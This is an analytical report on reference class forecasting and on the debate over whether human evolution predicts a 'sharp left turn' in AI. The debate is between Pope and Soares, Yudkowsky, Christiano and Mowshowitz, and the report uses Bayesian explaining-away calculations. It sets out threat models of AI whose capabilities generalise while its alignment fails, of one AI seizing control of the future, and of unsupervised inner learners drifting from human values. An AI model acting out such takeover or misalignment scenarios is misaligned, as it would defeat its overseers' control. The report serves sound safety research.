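# Does explaining a past transition weaken it as a guide to forecasting?

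## What is a reference class, and what does it mean to explain a past transition?

Reference class forecasting is a method of predicting how something will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and how often an outcome occurred among them is its base rate. The forecaster starts from the base rate rather than the details of the new case. British transport officials have budgeted for large road and rail projects this way since 2004. Some writers on economic growth and artificial intelligence apply the method more ambitiously, using great upheavals such as the spread of farming or the Industrial Revolution as their past cases.

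One objection applies to all of these forecasts. If someone works out why the past cases happened, and those causes do not apply today, it is unclear why those cases should still inform a forecast. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, pressed this objection hardest in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023). He was answering people who expect a "sharp left turn", an event in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general while the methods that kept it aligned with its designers' aims fail. They pointed to the human species, whose capabilities rose very fast by the standards of biological evolution. Pope replied that we know why that happened, and that the same causes are not at work in AI development. Whether this kind of reply succeeds matters as much to growth economists and railway planners as to people in AI.

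### The curriculum project

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his 2011 book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had made a detailed outline, written a couple of chapters and run a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

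Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had done after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of any among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skill and resources, and Fox rated it a little below average.

The team carried on anyway. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces an earlier telling from a 1993 article by Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo. In that version, nobody at the meeting disputed that Fox's figures were relevant, but they stopped talking about them. The book took eight more years. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

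Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting that had collided in that room. The team's first estimates came from the inside view, a forecast made from the causes at work in the case itself: so many chapters to write, so many weeks per chapter, a few months added for safety. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, a forecast made from the record of similar cases. Fox had held both kinds of knowledge all along, and his own first guess had still fallen within the team's optimistic range. (People also use the two terms more loosely, for instance to contrast one's own reasoning with deference to what others think. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* mentions a 2021 proposal to drop them for that reason.)

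The inside view went wrong because the team could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies. Kahneman and Tversky had already explained in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) why this happens so reliably. Each possible mishap is unlikely, so a planner ignores it, but the chance that at least one will happen can be large. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. The great attraction of the outside view is that it can work when the forecaster has no idea what the causes are, because the record of past projects already includes their effects.

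Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of the answer.

### How to make the forecast

In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky suggested a procedure that they had not yet tested systematically. Their example is a publisher who must predict a book's sales.

1. Choose a reference class. The publisher could take books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broad class gives plenty of data about books that may have little in common with this one. A narrow class gives close comparisons, but too few of them.
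2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. Suppose its books sell 4,000 copies on average, with some spread around that.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Judge how well such guesses predict outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, a rough figure is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
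5. Move the guess toward the class average to match. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The correlation determines how much weight to give the details of the case. With a correlation of 1, the publisher would keep the guess of 12,000, and with a correlation of 0, the forecast would be 4,000 for every book on the list. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) apply the same steps to a railway in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*. A planner guesses $4 billion, comparable railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation is again 0.6, so the corrected forecast is $5.2 billion.

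Planners often use a shorter version. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduces it to three steps: pick the class, find the distribution of its outcomes, and place the new project within it. Of the 172 completed British road projects in his data, four in five had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less, so a planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should add 32 percent to the estimate. The method was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated £255 million and added a quarter for contingencies, making about £320 million. Reviewers at the engineering firm Ove Arup, using Flyvbjerg's figures for past rail projects, estimated that the tram line had an even chance of staying within £357 million and a four-in-five chance of staying within £400 million.

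None of these calculations uses the reasons the earlier books sold or the earlier railways overran. But forecasters do make judgments about causes when they choose the reference class. Collins's *The outside view* quotes an example from Lovallo and Kahneman about a chemical company planning an olefin plant with a new processing technology. The obvious class is other olefin plants. A better one may be other chemical plants that used new technology, because the novelty of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does.

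### Why transitions are harder than projects

A transition is a past change in which the level or growth rate of something rose far faster than its earlier trend. This definition uses a method that Kahneman and Tversky recommended for development projects, which are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost. Measuring each change against its own earlier trend lets us put changes in brains, harvests and factory output in one class, but it doesn't show that they have a common cause.

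The most obvious difficulty is that there are so few cases. Removing one of Flyvbjerg's 172 roads would change any percentage by about half a point, while removing one of five transitions could change it by as much as twenty. A class made up only of transitions also contains no failures, whereas Fox's class included the teams that gave up and Flyvbjerg's included the roads that came in on budget. Without failures, the class cannot yield a base rate. Somebody would first have to count the occasions on which a jump might have happened but did not, and it is far from clear what would count as such an occasion.

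Kahneman and Tversky recognized that some problems have hardly any usable record. They called these "essentially unique" and gave the date of a cure for leukemia as an example. Flyvbjerg also admits that the method may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

The cases also differ greatly from one another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) makes this point in *The Outside View's Domain* through an invented dialogue. Plato argues that death must lead back to life because sleep leads back to waking, and he accuses anyone who objects of taking the inside view. His opponent Phaecrinon answers that Kahneman was generalizing over things almost as alike as flips of one coin. One textbook project faces much the same delays as the next, whereas sleep and death are internally different processes. One could also compare life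 to a candle, which burns down and does not relight. If two people each find their own class self-evident, they have no way to settle which one to use. But Plato has a good reply, which is that once we allow arguments about the class, every software manager will say that his own project belongs with the ones that finished on time.

The same problem arises in human history. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* treats the human jump as one event, which began when culture let people pass on what they had learned. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objects that the scientific revolution stands out as well. One could also add farming and industry. Human history can be counted as one transition or as many as four, and there is no agreed rule for deciding.

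### Mechanisms and descriptions

In this report, explaining a transition means giving its mechanism. Philosophers have defined "mechanism" in many ways, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that is broadly accepted, in which the mechanism of a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition doesn't require a mechanism to operate regularly, or even more than once, so a historical event can have a mechanism without being an instance of any law.

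Besides a list of parts, a forecaster needs to know what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that an explanation should let us work this out. We can combine the two ideas by defining a mechanism as the parts and causal steps that produced an outcome, described well enough to say what would have happened without them.

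A description can be accurate, and even useful for prediction, without meeting this standard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives some standard examples. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. A falling barometer predicts a storm without helping to cause it. The gas law describes how gases expand when heated but does not explain why.

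Accounts of transitions often stop at description. A curve that fits world output over ten thousand years describes an acceleration without explaining it. Saying that humanity "crossed a threshold" is also only a description until somebody specifies what the threshold was and what would have happened to a species that stayed just below it. This matters for the objection to reference classes, because someone who has only a name for the outcome can't check whether a mechanism is missing from the present case.

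### The argument

The absent-mechanism argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We know the mechanism that produced the past transition.
2. That mechanism is absent from the present case.
3. Therefore the past transition is no evidence about whether the present case will see one.

Suppose a town has two bakeries. One burns down in March, and by May the other is selling 380 loaves a day instead of 200. A baker in a second town hears about the jump in sales and wonders whether to buy a bigger oven. Then she learns about the fire. The burned bakery's customers still wanted bread, so they went to the only shop left. Without the fire, its sales would have stayed near 200. The baker in the second town has no rival whose customers could switch to her, so the other bakery's growth gives her no reason to buy the oven.

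The case seems clear only because we assumed that the fire accounts for the whole jump. Suppose instead that the burned bakery had been selling just 120 loaves a day, while sales at the other shop rose by 180. The remaining 60 loaves might come from a new taste for sourdough that is spreading through the whole region. That would be a shared cause, present in both the past case and the new one. The baker would then have some reason to consider buying ovens, even though the second town has had no fire.

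### Weaker evidence, no evidence, evidence against

People who accept some version of the argument often confuse three different conclusions, which some invented numbers can help distinguish. Suppose the baker at first thought her own sales had a 5 percent chance of jumping this year, then raised her estimate to 15 percent when she heard about the other shop's jump. Now she learns about the fire.

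If the fire explains only part of the jump, the past case is *weaker* evidence, and her estimate should fall, perhaps to 8 percent. If the fire explains all of it, and would have produced the same jump whatever the regional taste for bread, the past case is *no* evidence, and she should return to 5 percent, her estimate before she heard of the other shop. Her estimate should drop below 5 percent, say to 2 percent, only if the past case is evidence *against* a new jump. The fire alone doesn't make it so, and she would need a further fact, such as thirty years of flat sales at the other shop before the fire, which would count against a jump.

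When the baker lowers her estimate from 15 percent to 5, she is only withdrawing support that she should not have given the prediction. She has learned nothing that makes a jump less likely than she thought at the start. This is easy to confuse with finding evidence against the prediction, because her estimate falls in both cases.

Pope concludes that the human jump provides "no evidence" for a similar jump in AI, not that AI progress will be smooth. He names two ways it could speed up sharply. AI systems might do much of the research that improves AI, or they might seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, but he bases this on how AI development works, not on the human record. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought "no evidence" went too far. He argued that if human abilities had risen slowly over millions of years, we would surely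 think a sudden jump in AI less likely than we do now, so the jump that did happen must count as some evidence. Pope replied, in a comment on Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that the human jump was almost certain to happen whether or not there is a general tendency toward jumps, so it is not evidence either way about whether that tendency exists.

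## How did the argument arise in the debate over human evolution and AI?

Pope was mainly answering Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley that Yudkowsky had founded and Soares was running in 2022. Both expected AI to become dangerous suddenly, and both cited the human jump as a reason.

### The inference from human evolution

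Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, until it has mastered fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need practice at its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without many generations of natural selection for skill at rocket engineering.

Soares expects the AI's alignment with its designers' aims to fail at the same moment, and he again argues from evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because these usually led to descendants. Apes could not reason about reproduction, so they had only their appetites to guide them. Humans can reason about it, but they still eat and have sex because of those appetites, not for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to have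 sex without reproducing. Soares thinks an AI's good behavior in training will prove just as shallow once the AI can think for itself.

Some people tell Soares that no single AI could take control of the future, because somebody else would already have one nearly as good. He answers that the "one real example" we have of intelligence developing went differently. Natural selection worked continuously, he argues, yet capabilities rose sharply when humans arrived, and our machines now far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. He lists the usual replies but declines to argue with them. They are that natural selection is not an intelligent designer, that humans were not so far above the trend, and that the invention of culture caused the whole jump and nothing can outpace us the same way now that we have it. Pope's essay of the following year is close to a full defense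 of the reply about culture.

Soares has a second argument that does not depend on evolution. He expects capable systems to converge on similar ways of thinking, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He sees nothing comparable pulling their goals toward ours. If Pope is right about evolution, this argument is no weaker than before, but it no longer has its one historical example.

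The suddenness matters because a slower rise in ability would give developers at least some time to notice problems. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that developers can train an AI to behave well only under conditions where its failures kill nobody, and that the good behavior must then carry over to a much more capable system. He also argues that some problems will not appear until the system is dangerous.

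### Christiano's earlier reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already answered the part about speed in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected AI progress to be fast but continuous, with very powerful AI arriving before incredibly powerful AI. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth in economic history. The human jump in ability was a difficult case for this view, because chimpanzees are close relatives of ours but have almost no technology.

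Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes Christiano's answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that natural selection among chimpanzees was hardly favoring the ability to design tools, do science or build up a culture. If nothing has been improving an ability, simple changes may improve it enormously. Selection also cannot favor a skill for its usefulness to distant descendants. And it acts on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation, even when the group gains a great deal. A population can therefore change slowly in the traits that selection favors and very quickly in others. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful the whole time, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

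A reader raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was vastly better at technical work than other people even though his brain was about the same size. Christiano replied that his argument still applied to differences among humans, though more weakly, because selection came closer to favoring technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

Christiano limited how much the human jump could count as evidence, without claiming it was worthless. The limit appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which Yudkowsky comments on the essay passage by passage. It depends on how plausible Christiano's story was before anyone looked at the jump. Suppose we would have given the story a 25 percent chance, and that, if true, it would have produced a jump whether intelligence normally grows smoothly or in jumps. Then the chance of a jump was at least 25 percent if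 growth is normally smooth, and at most 100 percent if it normally comes in jumps. So the human jump can favor the view that intelligence normally grows in jumps by at most four to one. Someone who began with 10 percent confidence in that view could end up with at most about 31 percent, which is much less than Soares wanted from his one real example.

Yudkowsky called the reply an argument from ignorance. As he saw it, Christiano starts by assuming that progress is smooth, meets a case where it wasn't, observes that the circumstances were different, and goes back to his assumption. Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when someone deliberately aims for general ability. But he thought the human case was still evidence about which designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes. If adding them to a chimpanzee-like animal opened up so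 many new fields at once, then small changes with very large effects exist, and AI developers might find one too.

I think this is a serious objection to any such argument, because something still exists even if we can explain why a search was slow to find it. But the objection doesn't settle how fast AI will develop, since researchers looking for useful designs might first find a series of intermediate ones that natural selection had no reason to keep.

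Ngo questioned whether AI developers would do better than evolution, since they might also overlook a simple, powerful change for a long time. As an example, he cited AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He gave about a 30 percent chance that developers would continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more capable. He was also unsure about the biology. He gave a 45 percent chance to Christiano's view that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because selection did not directly favor it, and a 40 percent chance to the possibility that advanced culture is not much use to an animal without a more capable mind. He called these estimates very rough.

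### What Pope thinks happened

Christiano had explained the jump in human capabilities by what natural selection favored. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published in April 2023, instead explains it by what happens to an animal's learning when the animal dies.

The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest with 135 entries, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy held to find challenges to its own views on AI. Schukraft warns in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. They also gave a second prize to an essay that uses reference classes to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so they evidently did not think Pope had ruled out the method. The prize led Mowshowitz to write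 his reply to Pope.

Pope begins with a generation of some ordinary animal:

1. The animals are born.
2. They learn throughout their lives, making many billions of small changes in their brains between them.
3. They die, and everything they learned is lost.
4. Some have left more offspring than others, so the genes of the species shift slightly.

Only the shift in genes lasts, so the next generation starts learning from nothing, with very slightly different brains. Humans go through the same cycle, except that they teach some of what they know to their successors before they die. Their children learn from better material than their parents did, and can add to it.

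This matters because brains learn much faster than genes change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so each brain makes more than 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Most of what a person learns is lost when they die. If only one part in 10,000 permanently enters the culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope rounds this down and says that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

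The surviving fraction is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If one part in ten million survived, culture would still be about 120 times faster. The two would be equally fast only if the fraction were about one in 1.2 billion.

The more doubtful step is to treat one update in a brain as equal to one round of natural selection. Pope thinks this is generous to the other side, because a brain is probably the better learner of the two. But a round of selection draws on the lives and deaths of a whole population, and he gives no common unit for comparing them. I would take the 100,000 as a sign that the gap is very large, and not as a measurement. (Pope also treats the learning of other animals as completely lost, which some of his critics dispute.)

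Pope thinks our ancestors' brains improved gradually, without much to show for it, until culture let learning accumulate. On this account, the brain never had to become suddenly better. Similarly, hiring cleverer scientists would add little to the knowledge of a laboratory that shredded all its notebooks every evening, and an outsider might conclude that cleverness hardly matters. If somebody then started saving a few pages, the laboratory's knowledge would begin to grow quickly, although its scientists were no cleverer than before. Pope adds that a forecast about AI should depend on how individual minds improve with size and better design, and that this part of human evolution was smooth.

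### Why AI training has no such reserve

Soares and Yudkowsky compare natural selection to the training process that adjusts an AI model's internal settings. In their analogy, both are "outer" processes. Natural selection produced an "inner" process, the human brain, which then learned far faster than genes could change. By analogy, training might produce something inside an AI that learns far faster than the training itself.

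Pope replies that nobody trains AI in the way that evolution produced humans. To copy evolution, a developer would have to start a new learner from scratch, let it take billions of steps, delete it, make one small adjustment to the design, and start again. This process would inevitably speed up sharply once the learners found a way to leave something for their successors, but it would be an absurd use of a computing budget. The best method known in 2023 was to put the budget into training one large model, after some experiments on small ones that used little computing. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, its leading model at the time, from models trained with between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it used in the final training run, let alone a billion times more.

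Pope also mentions Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method with two levels of learning. It used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner level than on the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computing and got about the same performance. Since even that gap was mostly waste, Pope thinks a gap of several orders of magnitude is implausible.

Pope himself raises the objection that developers train each new model from scratch, so the computing that went into the old one seems to be lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. He answers that each leading model uses several times more computing than the one before, so there isn't much to recover. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest one, and reusing that computing perfectly would add about 11 percent. By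 contrast, Pope estimates that the reserve behind the human jump was roughly a billion times what was already in use.

Pope then says what an AI developer would have to do to repeat the human jump for the same reasons:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner, and a very obvious one, whose training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give that inner learner billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that created it.
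3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

Each condition corresponds to something in evolution. The brain is the inner learner. It learns through prediction and reward, and neither involves a goal of spreading genes. Natural selection never corrects what an animal is learning during its life. Pope says a developer who fears having built such a learner by accident should look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times more often than the outer process.

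Mowshowitz thought these conditions were too strict. An inner learner would have the same effects whether or not it was deliberately made or obvious. He also saw no reason to require a ratio of billions, since it might be enough for the inner learner to be better at the tasks that matter. The outer process would not have to leave it entirely unsupervised either, since weak supervision could also fail.

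Pope seems right about the first and last of these conditions, at least for speed. An inner learner's aim and whether anybody supervises it matter a great deal for alignment but very little for how fast it improves. The ratio does matter for speed, because without a large gap between the two levels there is no untapped capacity to release. But Pope's list leaves out the erasure of learning at death, which his explanation mainly relied on. A developer could meet all three conditions with a learner that kept everything it learned from the start, and its learning would then never suddenly begin to accumulate.

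Pope makes a similar argument about the condoms. Soares described creatures that evolution shaped in one environment and that behaved differently in another. Pope objects that evolution did not train any particular person. People learn from their own surroundings throughout their lives, so he thinks a modern human and an ancient one are more like two separate training runs on different data. Comparing them, he argues, gives no evidence about what happens when a developer trains one AI and then uses it in a new environment. Mowshowitz does not find this reassuring. He says that if everything depends on the details of each training run, we have to get those details right every time, for systems more capable than any before them.

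### The claim in its strongest form

Pope states a general principle that he calls extremely important. If we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then we have no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop. He says we should not use evolution as evidence for a sharp left turn, or even as an "illustrative example" of some mechanism or intuition that might lead to one.

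Mowshowitz took this to mean that explaining one event should stop people from citing evolution in any argument, and he thought the same standard would rule out nearly every reference class. Pope's sentence is narrower, covering only forecasts of how fast AI will develop, but he allows no exceptions among them.

The absent-mechanism argument needs only the part about evidence. The ban on illustrations is a separate claim, and I don't see how it follows from the two premises. An illustration can show how something would work without making it any more likely. An economics teacher could use the burned bakery to explain what happens to a shop when its rival closes, and nobody in the class would expect a fire. Pope himself compares AI systems that improve their own training data to human generations that learn from the last one's output. A vivid example may leave people expecting the outcome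 even when nobody has offered it as evidence, so one could defend the ban as a precaution. That defense rests on human psychology, and it would apply equally to an example whose mechanism nobody understood.

### The exploding cars

Pope illustrates the principle with an invented car company. Its engineers are trying to build very reliable cars, and their prototypes so far can't carry as much as one strong person. Somebody warns them that more powerful versions will tend to burst into flames. None of the prototypes has done this, but the cars of an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded at random. The engineers investigate and discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps.

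Pope says the engineers can learn roughly nothing from this, except not to take advice about cars from space clowns. They can avoid the explosions by not using landmines, and they have no reason to fear that cars tend to explode whoever builds them. He also rules out the possibility that EVO-Inc.'s managers greedily cut corners or naively underestimated the difficulty of the job. If they had, the engineers would have reason to worry, because any human company might share those faults.

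He adds that the wrong lesson could do harm. Ordinary cars can catch fire in a crash too, because they carry fuel. If the engineers studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes without asking what caused them, they might put armor between the driver and the wheels to stop flying fragments, which would not protect the fuel tank. A bad reference class can therefore lead people to prepare for the wrong danger as well as expect the wrong outcome.

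Mowshowitz answered by adding to the story. Suppose we learned that major corporations were using landmines as hubcaps, and that they had still captured most of the market and, until recently, built the best cars in the world. That would be well worth knowing, because it would help us judge whether to trust corporations, or people in general, to notice obvious dangers and build safe products.

Making EVO-Inc. successful brings the story closer to evolution, which produced the only general intelligence we know of. In Pope's version, the company is so ridiculous that it is hard to imagine learning anything from it. But Mowshowitz also turns the story into evidence about how manufacturers behave, while the engineers wanted to know whether their own cars would explode. If they have checked their hubcaps and found no landmines, EVO-Inc.'s success gives them no new reason to expect a landmine explosion.

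The landmines might be a reason to check the new cars for other dangers. Mowshowitz replaces the clowns in Pope's story with ordinary corporations, and an ordinary corporation that fits landmines to cars must have something wrong with its judgment. If that fault is common among manufacturers, it is a shared cause that could produce a quite different danger in the new cars. Pope wrote his story so that no such cause existed. That is legitimate in a story, but he and his critics disagree about whether evolution and AI development have a cause in common.

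### Fast progress by other routes

Pope still allows that AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. He thinks AI research could accelerate around the time AI systems contribute more to it than humans do. An AI seeking its own training data could, for instance, improve at bioengineering by running experiments and learning from the results much faster than human scientists do.

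He thinks the route AI takes matters, even if both lead to fast progress. Neither route would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than everything before it, so he expects a smaller jump than the human one. Developers could study both processes in existing systems and run safety experiments on them. He also expects the gains to be less general. Humans became good at so many things because generations extended their knowledge into one field after another, and he sees no reason for an AI to become good at everything at once without equally broad data. He expects most alignment methods to keep working through such a jump, but he considers training on data the AI selects itself the riskier route, because it could gradually lead the AI away from human values.

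Mowshowitz doubted that these routes differed much from the human one. He likened AI systems that help to improve AI to people who work out better ways to teach, and AI systems that gather new training data to parents and teachers preparing lessons for children. By Pope's own account, such teaching is how humans made their jump. Pope granted the likeness but called it vague, because AI development has no reserve of wasted learning on the human scale. Pope's second premise therefore depends on how we describe the mechanism. If the mechanism is that learners begin to build on what earlier learners found out, AI development may well repeat it, but if it is that a reserve of learning a billion times larger than the process in use suddenly becomes available, Pope has a good case that AI development lacks it.

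## What happens to the evidence, in probability, once a mechanism is found?

Pope's principle relies on a pattern in probability called explaining away. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010), a short guide to diagrams of cause and effect, gives the simple example of a bell that rings whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads.

Suppose you hear the bell but can't see the coins. The coins can land in four equally likely ways, and the bell rings in the three that include heads. The first coin shows heads in two of those three, so the chance that it landed heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If you then learn that the second coin landed heads, only two of the four ways are left, and the first coin shows heads in one of them, so the chance returns to 1/2. The second coin is enough to explain the bell, so the bell is no longer evidence that the first coin landed heads. If you had learned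 instead that the second coin landed tails, you would know that the first landed heads, because the bell needs at least one heads to ring.

This fall in the probability of one possible cause of an event, when we find another sufficient cause, is called explaining away. It can look odd, because neither coin influences the other. But Pearl (2014) points out in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* that two independent causes become dependent once we learn about an effect they share. In a more familiar example, seeing a wet pavement makes rain more likely, and then noticing that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely again.

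In the argument about AI, the bell stands for the human jump. One coin stands for some general tendency for intelligence to jump as it grows, which would also apply to AI, and the other stands for a mechanism found only in human evolution.

### Pope's likelihoods

To update on a piece of evidence, we compare how likely it was if the hypothesis is true with how likely it was if the hypothesis is false. We divide the first probability by the second, then multiply the old odds on the hypothesis by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change.

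Pope replied to Mowshowitz that the human jump was almost certain with or without a general tendency toward jumps, which implies a likelihood ratio close to 1. As Pope reconstructs Soares's view, the jump was almost certain if there is such a tendency and almost impossible if there isn't, which would make the jump very strong evidence for the tendency.

Pope and Soares therefore disagree about one probability, that of a human jump in a world with no general tendency toward jumps. That probability depends on what else we know. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* says the jump is easy to predict "once you condition on" the wasteful way evolution used learning. Someone who doesn't know about this waste could reasonably think a jump unlikely without a general cause, then change their mind on learning of it.

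### An example with two causes

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Let G be a shared cause, a general tendency toward jumps. We give G a 0.30 chance of being real, and if it is real, it produces a jump in any one case with probability 0.80. Let M be a local mechanism that had a 0.20 chance of being present in the past case. If M was present, it would have produced a jump with probability 0.95. G and M act independently, and nothing else causes jumps.

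If both are at work, a jump fails to happen only when both fail to produce one. The chance of that is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the chance of a jump is 0.99. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, call this rule for combining causes the "noisy-or", and describe it as the one researchers use most for effects with several causes. It gives four possibilities:

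| Is G real? | Was M present? | Chance of this combination | Chance of a jump, given the combination | Chance of the combination and a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.0594 |
| Yes | No | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.1920 |
| No | Yes | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.1330 |
| No | No | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.3844, the overall chance of a jump. The two rows where G is real contribute 0.2514 of this. So when a forecaster learns that the jump happened, the probability of G rises from 0.30 to 0.2514 / 0.3844 = 0.65. The probability of M rises too, from 0.20 to 0.50.

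Next the forecaster learns that M was present. Only the first and third rows are left, and G's share of them is 0.0594 / 0.1924 = 0.31, so G has lost nearly all the support it gained from the jump.

But historians can rarely be certain about a mechanism. Suppose that after weighing all the evidence, including the jump, the forecaster is 70 percent sure that M was present. G has a probability of 0.31 if M was present, and must be real if M was absent, because nothing else could have caused the jump. The probability of G is therefore 0.70 × 0.31 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.52. The jump still has about three-fifths of its original effect, partly because the other evidence raised the probability of M only from 0.50, where the jump alone had put it, to 0.70. Even if the forecaster were 90 percent sure of M, the probability of G would be 0.38.

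In a new case where M is absent, such as AI development, only G can produce a jump, so the probability of a jump is 0.80 times the probability of G. That is 0.24 before any evidence and 0.52 once the forecaster learns of the past jump. It then falls to 0.25 if M was certainly present in the past case, or to 0.41 if M is 70 percent likely to have been present.

So a full explanation puts the forecaster back where they started, like the baker who learned about the fire. The figure for G ends at 0.31 instead of 0.30 only because M had a one-in-twenty chance of failing, in which case G might have produced the jump. If M never failed, the figure would return to exactly 0.30. It can't drop below that, because G never makes a jump less likely.

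The example also shows how Soares and Pope could both be right, given what each takes as known. The past jump is 4.4 times as probable with G as without it before the forecaster learns about M, but only 1.04 times as probable afterwards.

### Adding a third cause

The assumption that nothing else causes jumps is convenient but hard to believe. Cruz and colleagues describe a standard way to relax it by adding a "leakage" term for all unlisted causes. Suppose these causes had a 0.10 chance of producing the past jump by themselves, and that they existed only in the past case.

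| What the forecaster knows | G, two causes | New jump, two causes | G, with a third cause | New jump, with a third cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the past case | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| The jump happened | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| The jump happened, and M is 70% likely | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| The jump happened, and M was present | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The third cause matters most while M is in doubt. It makes the jump weaker evidence for G from the start, because the jump has one more possible cause. It also means that ruling out M raises the probability of G only to 0.78, rather than proving that G is real. Once the forecaster is sure of M, the third cause makes almost no difference.

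The unlisted cause could also be one that the new case shares. Suppose it has a 0.10 chance of being real and always produces a jump. The chance of a new jump is then 0.32 at the start, 0.63 after the forecaster hears about the past jump, and 0.32 again once M is certain. A sufficient mechanism removes the jump's support for every other independent cause, including causes nobody has thought of. This strengthens Pope's argument because he doesn't have to guess which general tendency his opponents have in mind, provided he is right that culture was enough by itself.

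### An explanation that might be true

A past jump still counts as evidence when somebody has only suggested a plausible local cause. In the example, the jump raises the probability of G to 0.65 even though the forecaster knows all along that M is possible. The jump stops supporting G only when there is reason to think M was actually present.

*The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* (Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado, 2018) reports that people often treat evidence as worthless when two competing explanations predict it equally well. In one scenario, Ann is tested for traces of explosives but says she has only handled a deck of cards. The test has a 94 percent chance of being positive if she has handled explosives, and the same chance if she has handled the cards. A positive result supports both claims, because she might have done neither. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining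 Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth* reports that the 49 participants recognized this in only 40 percent of trials. With negative results, they answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

Two of the study's three experiments had around 200 participants each, and the error persisted even when the researchers told people that both explanations could be false. *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision* describes a later attempt to replicate the first experiment, which failed but had only 16 participants. Treating the evidence as neutral is correct only if exactly one of the explanations must be true, but G and M could both have been at work in the past case, or neither.

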